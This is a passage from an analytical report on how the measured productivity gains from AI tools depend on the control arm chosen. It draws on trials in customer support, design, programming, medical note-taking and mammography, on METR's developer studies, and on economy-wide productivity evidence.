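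The gain varied widely with skill and experience. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues an hour, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced and most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The AI supplier had trained the tool to give extra weight to chats by the best agents, so it passed on advice that those agents already knew. The widely quoted gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices come from an earlier version of the paper, from 2023.

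This is a gain over people using existing tools, at least those of 2020. The agents without AI had weekly coaching from a manager and could presumably open the technical documents that the tool linked to.

GPT-3 is several generations out of date, but a later trial shows more clearly what the control group had. In early 2024 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 support agents, all with less than a year in the job. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that the other half had a panel showing each customer's orders and past contacts, and a keyword-searchable library of ready-made replies and procedures. A chatbot had already tried to solve each customer's problem before the customer reached any of these agents.

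Access to the new assistant cut the time to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, or about three seconds. Whole chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days.

The effect was small partly because agents used the assistant's suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The researchers estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%. At the American company, access to the tool cut chat time by 8.5%.

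Alibaba's library of replies may explain part of the difference, because an agent who can look up an approved answer in seconds has less to gain from an AI that suggests one. But the work also differed. The American company's agents dealt with technical problems that took 40 minutes to solve, while Alibaba's handled refunds and deliveries under fixed rules that the AI could not change. Inexperience among Alibaba's agents is unlikely to explain the difference, because new agents gained the most at the American company.

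### Designers and programmers

*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Figma, which makes design software, tested a new AI product against its older one. The participants were 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't normally design it. Each had to make three changes to a social media app, such as adding an item to a menu. Half of each group used Figma Make, which edits a design in response to typed instructions. The other half made the changes by hand in Figma's ordinary editor and could look things up online.

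People with the AI tool took about 20% less time, averaged across the three tasks. The baseline is strong because designers use Figma's editor for this kind of work. All four researchers work for Figma, although an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

The average combines two groups with very different results. Among people who finished, product managers saved 35% of their total time and designers 17%, and one version of the analysis found no significant saving for designers. Designers gained mainly on the hardest task, a panel of comments that opens with a click. They may be quicker by hand on the easiest changes, and outside the trial they could work that way. In the trial, people with AI had to start each task with it, so the results may understate the tool's value to designers.

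For product managers, the control arm is not the real incumbent. A manager who needs a design changed would normally ask a designer. The published differences imply roughly these times for all three tasks:

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 65 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Designer | 44 minutes | 37 minutes |

Managers with AI were 23 minutes faster than managers without it but only about two minutes faster than designers working by hand. The company may still gain, because the manager doesn't have to explain the change to someone else and wait for it. But about a quarter of the managers with AI failed to finish the hardest task, and the times leave out those failures.

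The best-known workplace trials of AI for programmers took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer in 2022 and 2023. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. The companies gave some of them GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a person typed. The control group kept their normal programming software and could search online for the snippets Copilot would have suggested.

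The researchers counted pull requests, which are batches of finished code that a developer submits for review. They estimated Copilot's effect on developers who used it, since 30–40% of those with access never tried it.

| Company | Rise in pull requests | Standard error | Weight in the combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | 18% | 19 points | 30% |
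| Electronics manufacturer | 54% | 43 points | 6% |
| Combined | 26% | 10 points | 100% |

The estimates have large standard errors, which means they might be far from the truth by chance. The combined result is compatible with any gain between about 6% and 46%. Accenture ran a second trial but abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial would lower the combined gain to 21%.

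This gain is also over people with current tools, but those tools changed during the trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months into the Microsoft trial, so some people in the control group may have used AI other than Copilot. By April 2023, so many of them were asking for Copilot that Microsoft ended the trial early.

Coding tools have advanced from Copilot's early autocomplete to writing whole features. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) covers a company that set out to double its developers' output. Pull requests per developer rose about 12% when developers began using AI, and reached 1.5 times the old level as they used it more. The baseline is each developer's own earlier work. The company didn't choose at random who would use AI, so some of the rise may have another cause, such as developers adopting it when they had more code to write.

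None of these results shows whether a company that already pays for one AI model should switch to another. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that the randomised field experiments with coding tools compare having AI with not having it.

### Doctors' notes

Hospitals have tested AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares what people expected from AI with what controlled studies found. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, the control group wrote notes in their usual way. Doctors with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time on notes. Those with Microsoft's DAX spent 1.7% less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

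Microsoft had advertised an average saving of five minutes per consultation, which was unlikely if it referred to notes alone. Before they had AI, doctors in one study spent only 5.1 minutes on each note, and those in another spent 5.3 minutes on each patient's documentation, so a five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of that time. With AI, both groups saved less than a minute. The advertised figure may have included other work, and Lobentanzer gives this kind of mismatch between measures as one reason expectations run too high.

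Two other reasons apply beyond medicine. Workers often don't use the tool (the scribes recorded only about a third of visits), and they have to check what it produces. Users can also misjudge the result, as programmers did in METR's early-2025 trial. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought AI had reduced the time they spent on notes, but overall their impressions weren't related to the change the researchers measured.

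A result below expectations can still be an improvement over the existing tool. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and an AI scribe saves her 45 seconds on each, she gains 15 minutes a day. To decide whether the scribe is worth its price, a hospital can compare that price with the cost of 15 minutes of a doctor's time.

### Two radiologists instead of one

The largest of these trials, MASAI, had an unusually strong control arm, in which two radiologists examined every mammogram, as they normally do in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Between 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system with AI. The AI estimated which scans were more likely to show cancer, sent those to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

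The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control arm, and did 44.2% less reading. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller difference, 6.1 compared with 5.1, that was not statistically significant (*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the trial's separate analyses).

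Finding more cancers is only useful if those cancers would have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of "interval" cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result met that standard. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms.

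With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the remaining extra cancers might otherwise have stayed hidden until the next screening, when they could have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. So the 29% rise in detection doesn't mean that women's health improved by 29%.

MASAI measured a gain over the method Sweden used, so it is strong evidence for Swedish hospitals. Its workload result would not apply in a country where only one radiologist reads each scan. Double reading requires 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, and cutting that by 44.2% leaves about 1,116. A clinic with single reading needs only 1,000, so it would have about 12% more reading to do if it adopted the system MASAI tested.

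A Korean study tested AI in a programme with single reading. Radiologists with AI support found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, an increase of about 14%. This result is more relevant than MASAI's to what AI might add where one radiologist works alone, although the study was not randomised.

### Why the results can't be averaged

The studies so far had very different control arms, and their results don't line up neatly with how strong those were:

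| Study | What the control arm could use | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cruces and colleagues | Only the report supplied | Scores 0.83–1.24 standard deviations higher |
| Hong and colleagues | The web, without AI | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Ni and colleagues | Reply library and customer records | Chats 1.1% shorter |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Usual support tools and coaching | 15% more issues resolved an hour |
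| Stewart and colleagues | Ordinary design software and the web | About 20% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Ordinary programming software | 26% more pull requests |
| Gommers and colleagues | Two radiologists for every scan | 29% more cancers found, 44% less reading |

The study with the weakest baseline found the largest test-score gains, as one would expect. But the breast screening trial found a large improvement even against a strong control arm, and in the biology trial AI's advantage over the web alone was hard to detect. The tools, tasks and workers vary too much between studies to attribute the differences in results to the baselines.

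Researchers often convert different results to standard deviations to make them comparable, but this can make the comparison worse. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, because many of them submitted none in a typical week. A 27% rise is therefore only about 0.16 standard deviations. In Argentina, AI raised scores by at least five times as much on that scale. Most of this difference comes from how erratic a programmer's weekly output is, and it is weak evidence of which group gained more useful work.

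Some of these results also measure the effect of having access to AI, while others measure the effect of using it. Cui and colleagues' 26% applies to developers who used Copilot, but the 1.1% from Alibaba applies to all agents who had access, including those who ignored the tool. Alibaba's comparable figure for use is 4.1%. The effect of use is the one to look at when judging how good a tool is, but a manager deciding whether to buy it needs the effect of access at the rate her own staff will use it.

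Results can be hard to combine even when trials test similar tools. Cui and colleagues estimated Copilot's effect separately at each of their three companies and averaged the estimates. They did not analyse the data together because the electronics manufacturer had given everyone Copilot within weeks, while the other two had kept a control group for months. The mammography review averaged the results of MASAI, the Korean study and a third study and got a 13% rise in detection, but it advised against using the figure because the studies had tested different uses of AI. The Korean study tested AI as help for a single radiologist, the third study as a replacement for one of two, and MASAI as a way to decide which scans needed two.

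Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems. The tool, task and measure stay the same while the workers' skill varies, and a skilled worker is a stronger baseline than an unskilled one. In four of the studies, AI helped the weaker group more: less educated people in Argentina, product managers (compared with designers) at Figma, and weaker support agents at both companies. At Alibaba, the lowest-rated agents gained 0.81 points on a five-point scale, while the highest-rated lost 0.28. These top agents began to spend more time in other chats and reply more slowly, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

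This pattern has exceptions. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI gave business advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya. The advice had no significant effect on average, but entrepreneurs who were already doing well gained and those who were struggling did worse. A support agent can often send a suggested reply unchanged, but a business owner has to decide which advice suits her business, and that may take the skill that struggling owners lack.

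## What happens when earlier AI is the tool being replaced?

Most workplace trials so far had a control group without AI. Researchers now find it hard to recruit such a group among programmers, many of whom use AI all day and don't want to stop. METR ran into this problem partway through its studies of how much AI speeds up software work. Its first trial, in early 2025, compared working with AI to working without it, but by November 2026 METR was comparing a new model with an older one.

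### A trial in which AI slowed people down

For the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each.

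The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on roughly half of the tasks. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they had their usual editor and a search engine but no generative AI. The baseline was therefore a developer with current software, and it was a strong baseline because the developers knew the code so well.

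Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew exactly when it would help would not have been slowed down. The slowdown must therefore come partly from developers misjudging when to use it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted a slower method because it was easier. Screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

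This result seems to conflict with the 26% rise in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found with a weaker tool, but the two studies had different developers and used different measures. A developer can submit more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, whereas Becker and colleagues defined each task before deciding whether to allow AI. In their trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so counting lines would have made the AI look like a success.

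The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew better. Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

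| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a time saving, but both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, they suggest AI had stopped slowing developers down and might be helping a little. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the trial was losing the cases where AI helped most.

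To enter a task in METR's trial, a developer had to accept an even chance of doing it without AI. Some developers refused to take part because of this. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR that they held back some of their tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to agree to work without AI.

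Leaving a single task out of a trial can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers find no saving. The statistical method of METR's first trial gives short and long tasks equal weight. Under that method, the estimated saving would be about 21% with all ten tasks and still zero without the tenth.

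Other problems affected the tasks that did enter the study. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is, and AI looks less useful. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

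METR therefore treats its estimates as a likely lower bound. For example, if the new developers held back a fifth of their work, and AI would have cut the time for that part by 60%, the true saving was about 15%, not 4%.

But the argument relies on developers knowing where AI helps, and those in the first trial had misjudged its average effect by about 40 percentage points. They could still have known which tasks suited AI best. Their estimates of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), although recognising a long task is easier than recognising one that AI will shorten. METR is probably right about the direction of the bias, but the trial can't show its size.

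### What people say they gain

A survey needs no control group. In the survey of 349 technical workers described earlier, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. METR asked about value in three ways: how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement, and what share of the value would remain.

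The gap comes from tasks that people would otherwise have skipped, like the dashboard described earlier. METR gives a more extreme example, in which an academic spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is 36 hours of ordinary work and four hours on a website that would have taken 120. All of this would take 156 hours without AI, so the academic appears to work 3.9 times as fast. But few academics would spend three weeks on a website. If this one is worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, the week produces the value of 44 hours, or 1.1 times as much as a week without AI.

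Like Fogel's social saving, the larger figure overstates the gain because it prices today's tasks at the old cost. Comparing speeds on someone's old tasks can also understate the gain, because it leaves out any valuable job they couldn't do before AI.

METR also asked about other years, using a single form of the value question. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The March 2025 answer can be compared with a measurement because METR's first trial was under way then. Developers in that trial believed they worked roughly 1.3 times as fast with AI, but their measured speed with AI was about 0.84 times their speed without it.

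If respondents exaggerated equally for both years, the growth from 1.3 to 2 could still be right. That growth would mean a year of progress made people about 1.5 times as productive as they were with the older tools. If the starting point were 0.84 instead of 1.3, the same growth would bring the total gain to only 1.3 times by March 2026. This calculation mixes two groups of people, since most respondents were not experts on million-line projects, but it shows how much a wrong starting point can change the total even when the later growth is correct.

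METR has other reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own employees, who know about the first trial, reported lower gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been the most willing to finish a long survey.

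### A newer model against an older one

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) did not require anyone to give up AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further on new data).

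People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

The design fixes several problems of the 2025 trials. Participants couldn't hold back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI, because they didn't choose the task. Nobody had a strong reason to refuse, since everyone got a capable model. METR also compared the time needed to reach the same result, which avoided counting worse work as faster work.

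For a laboratory that already uses Opus 4.6, switching to Fable 5 would save about 3.6 hours of a researcher's time on a job like this one. That time is worth $180 to $540 at the rates METR paid developers in its earlier trials, which were $50 and $150 an hour. The switch would therefore save money if the extra computing for Fable 5 cost less than that. A comparison of Fable 5 with an unaided researcher would not help the laboratory make this decision.

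But one task is a narrow basis for a general claim. A program's running time is easy to measure, so both the person and the AI can try a change and see at once whether it worked. There is also usually some way to make a program faster still, so a better model has room to do better. The result could be very different for writing a paper or choosing which experiment to run. It also comes from a pilot, which METR published as a research note with less review than its main reports.

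Evidence from everyday programming suggests that the gain from a newer model can be too small to detect. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 was released, an American export-control directive led to a 19-day suspension of access. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* used the suspension as a natural experiment, following 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and comparing them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

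The main measure was the share of pull requests merged into the project within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when the developers had Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Among developers who moved to a newer model at one of five other upgrades during 2026, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged each week rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch, but anything from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise would fit the data.

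The share of pull requests that were merged had little room to rise, because it was already about 95% before the upgrades. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request carried out 95% of the merges, so a merge mostly meant that the developer was satisfied. The weekly count has no such ceiling, but it doesn't record time, so a developer who finishes the same work faster looks no more productive. After the suspension, the former users also named Fable 5 in only 27% of their pull requests, so any benefit would have been diluted.

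These results are compatible with METR's. The difference between models was probably smaller in the suspension study, which compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, than in the pilot, which compared it with the older Opus 4.6. The suspension study also suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already handle. A new model adds little to such work, even if it is much better at harder problems. It would add more if developers started giving it those problems, but the study found no sign of this in the first weeks.

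An experiment by Merali, which the study cites, found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for assigned tasks in consulting, data analysis and management by about 8%. That makes people about 1.09 times as fast, much less than the 1.8 times in METR's pilot, which involved a different kind of work.

### Can the gains be multiplied?

If the first AI model makes a job twice as fast as doing it by hand, and the second makes it 1.5 times as fast as the first did, the second is three times as fast as hand work. In symbols, if T₀ is the time without AI and T₁ and T₂ are the times with each model,

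T₀ / T₂ = (T₀ / T₁) × (T₁ / T₂)

The equation holds only if T₁ means the same thing in both fractions. The two comparisons must cover the same tasks, done by similar people to the same standard.

Suppose a developer designs new features and writes automated tests for them. Model A is good at writing tests, so the developer starts writing five times as many. Then model B replaces model A.

| | By hand | Model A | Model B |
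|---|---|---|---|
| One batch of tests | 10 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| One design | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Original work: one batch, one design | 20 hours | 12 hours | 11 hours |
| New work: five batches, one design | 60 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours |

In a trial on the original work, model A is 1.67 times as fast as working by hand. In a later trial on the new work, model B is 1.33 times as fast as model A. Both results are correct, but their product, 2.2, is not model B's speedup over working by hand on either kind of work. Model B is 1.8 times as fast as working by hand on the original work and four times as fast on the new work. The product is wrong because the trials used different mixes of tasks, and people chose the second mix only after model A had made tests less time-consuming.

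This happened to some extent in METR's second trial, where developers said they attempted different types of tasks with AI agents. Some also said the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI. The estimate also depends on which developers are measured. In that trial, the estimated speedup was 1.22 times for returning developers and 1.04 times for new ones. The difference could be due to chance, but a researcher who needs one number for late 2025 would have to choose between the two estimates or average them.

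Errors also compound. If five successive comparisons each overstate the gain by 10%, their product overstates the total by 61%. Random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. Companies would introduce such a bias by reporting only the tasks on which their new model did best.

A shared control arm without AI makes most of this multiplication unnecessary. If both of METR's 2025 trials had been sound, dividing the first result by the second would show how much AI had improved between them. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial, and 0.82 times as long for the returning developers in the second, so the later tools would be about 1.45 times as fast as the earlier ones. METR considers its data only very weak evidence for the size of this increase, because the later control arm had lost so many of the relevant tasks.

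Paying people more to work without AI could bring some of those tasks back, and METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay. Even then, the trials would not measure the gain over how developers worked before AI. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone who has written little code by hand for two years may be slower at it than before, and in a new trial that loss of practice would be included in AI's measured advantage. Even the control arm of METR's first trial was not entirely free of AI, because it allowed search engines, which sometimes use it.

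### Looking for the total in old records

Comparing current work with records from before AI avoids the problem of lost practice. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this that AI coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

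The effect of extra code on research output depends on how heavily research relies on coding. In one common economic model, if coding contributes a third of the value of research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because two is the cube root of eight. If coding contributes only a fifth, output rises to about 1.5 times its original level.

Kwa also assumes that a line of code represents as much work as it did before 2025. There is reason to doubt this, because developers with AI in METR's first trial wrote 47% more lines for the same expected work. The extra lines may have added useful features, or they may only have made the code longer. If Anthropic's code had grown by the same proportion for no benefit, the eightfold rise would shrink to 5.4 times, and the doubling to about 1.8 times. METR has since independently assessed AI research acceleration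 at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Records of current AI use are another way to estimate the gain. In an analysis listed in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. She looked for an upper limit on the gain because there was no control group. Transcripts include tasks that people would never have done by hand, so adding up the hours those tasks would have taken repeats the mistake with the academic's website.

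METR also asked its survey respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because an AI model had estimated the salaries, and partly because most of the value of faster work goes to the employer. It suggests that a future survey ask employers the same question and actually take away some respondents' AI tools for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to answer carefully, but their answers would still include the disruption of losing tools they had come to depend on.

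## Why have gains on tasks not become equal gains in output?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s. From 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by close to 3% a year, and economists traced much of the faster growth to computer makers and to industries, such as retail, that had reorganised around computers.

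In trials, AI helps people write more code and resolve more customers' problems, but its effect on national output is hard to find. AI may add little to the tools firms already had, but the output figures don't prove this, just as the weak productivity figures of 1987 did not prove that computers were barely better than typewriters.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David argued that computers were following the same path as electric motors. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half of it until around 1920.

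In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and put each machine where a belt could reach it. The shafts and belts had to keep turning even when only one machine was in use.

At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. They gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also use cheaper single-storey buildings, move materials with overhead cranes, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new factory and engineers who knew how to design one, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to scrap it.

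Productivity in American manufacturing finally accelerated in the 1920s. David calculated that the spread of these smaller motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration. Comparing an electric motor with the steam engine it replaced in 1900 would have shown a small gain, which was correct for a factory that changed nothing else. The same comparison would have missed most of electricity's value in 1925.

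### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics while it is under way. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this effect the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It takes five of them off production for two years to redesign its work around a new technology. When the five return, all 100 workers produce 8% more.

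| | Goods sold in a year | Output per worker in the statistics | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Each year of the redesign | $9.5 million | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Afterwards | $10.8 million | $108,000 | $108,000 |

Statisticians count the five people as workers but don't count what they make, because nobody buys or sells a redesigned way of working. Measured productivity therefore falls by 5% and then jumps by almost 14%, which looks like a J on a graph. The last column treats the redesign as an investment worth what it cost, like a new machine. The dip disappears, and some of the later gain is a return on the $1 million the firm invested.

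Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have raised the level of American total factor productivity (TFP) in 2017 by about 16%. If firms are making similar investments in AI, today's figures understate its effect. But weak figures don't show whether a technology is at the bottom of a J or will never add much.

### How much AI has added so far

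American output per hour rose by 2.7% in 2024, compared with 1–1.5% a year since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Brynjolfsson, who is optimistic, has a $400 bet with the economist Robert Gordon on how much productivity will grow this decade. The bet is on total growth, so Brynjolfsson could win it for reasons unrelated to AI.

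In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on productivity growth appears small so far. They attribute the recent pickup mainly to factors that were present before generative AI spread, but they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, calculates that American labour productivity has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). He thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point in total. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, it is now about 4% higher than expected, and AI would account for roughly an eighth of the difference.

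Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same reporter that he sees no AI miracle. By his calculations, the rise in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP), which rises only if the same workers and equipment produce more. Using data available by July, he found that TFP had fallen in 2026.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. The others chose between "small" and "large" effects, which the researchers counted as 2.5% and 7.5%. The average effect was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year.

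The estimate has since risen. Orrell (2026) reports in *THE DAILY SCRAPE* that, in a revised version of the paper, executives credit AI with 0.2 percentage points of productivity growth a year so far and expect 0.6 points a year over the next three years. The Bank of England's November report, quoted in Heaton (2026), *Half a per cent in three years*, gives about 0.5% over three years for British firms, compared with less than 0.3% in the earlier version of the international survey.

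Executives assess what AI has changed at their own firms, so they are roughly comparing it with the tools those firms would otherwise use. But their answers are too coarse to capture very small gains. An executive whose firm became 0.3% more productive would probably report no effect, and the researchers would record a zero. If the 89% who reported no effect had in fact gained 0.3% on average, the original estimate would almost double, but it would still be less than 0.2% a year.

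Other evidence is mixed. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). According to Orrell, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker had risen at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500. Several of those seven sell AI or the computing it runs on, so their results reflect supplying AI more than using it.

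*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) reports a more positive result. Highfill and Samuels work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's GDP figures. In their main model, which compares industries, AI appears to raise productivity and reduce the inputs firms need, but this result was less robust in an alternative model.

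### One faster step in a chain

A gain on one task can shrink before it reaches a firm's customers. Economists call the share that reaches them the pass-through. Suppose a software team needs 100 hours to produce a new feature, including 40 hours of writing code, and AI halves the coding time.

| | Writing | Review | Testing and release | Total hours per feature | Features per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
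| Before AI | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| Writing twice as fast | 20 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 12.5 |
| Writing twice as fast, review slower | 20 | 40 | 30 | 90 | 11.1 |
| Writing takes no time | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 16.7 |

If a team spends 40% of its time writing code and 30% reviewing it, doubling the speed of writing lets it produce only 25% more features, because the other work takes as long as before. If AI-written code also takes a third longer to review, the team produces only 11% more. Even if writing took no time and review took no longer than before, output would rise by two-thirds.

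These figures assume that people who finish writing early can help with the other steps. If the reviewers are a separate group with 300 hours available, they can review ten features, however much code arrives. If each review now takes 40 hours, they can review only seven and a half. The team would then release a quarter fewer features than before it had AI, even though it writes code twice as fast.

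### More code at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this kind of loss at 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a program that tracks engineering teams' work. The data cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026, including meetings, completed tasks and changes to code. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not.

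They studied two kinds of tool. "Assistants" suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat. "Agents" carry out longer tasks with less supervision.

| Change after the firm adopted the tool | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (code submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but for assistants only the increase in commits was significant. These effects are averages across whole firms, including programmers who did not use the tools.

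Chen and Stratton then counted finished work. Many software teams list their tasks as "issues" in a program called Jira and group them into larger projects called "epics". A team resolves an issue once the code is running in its product. After firms adopted agents, the numbers of resolved issues and epics rose slightly, but the increases could have been due to chance. The estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%, which is about half the 23% rise in pull requests.

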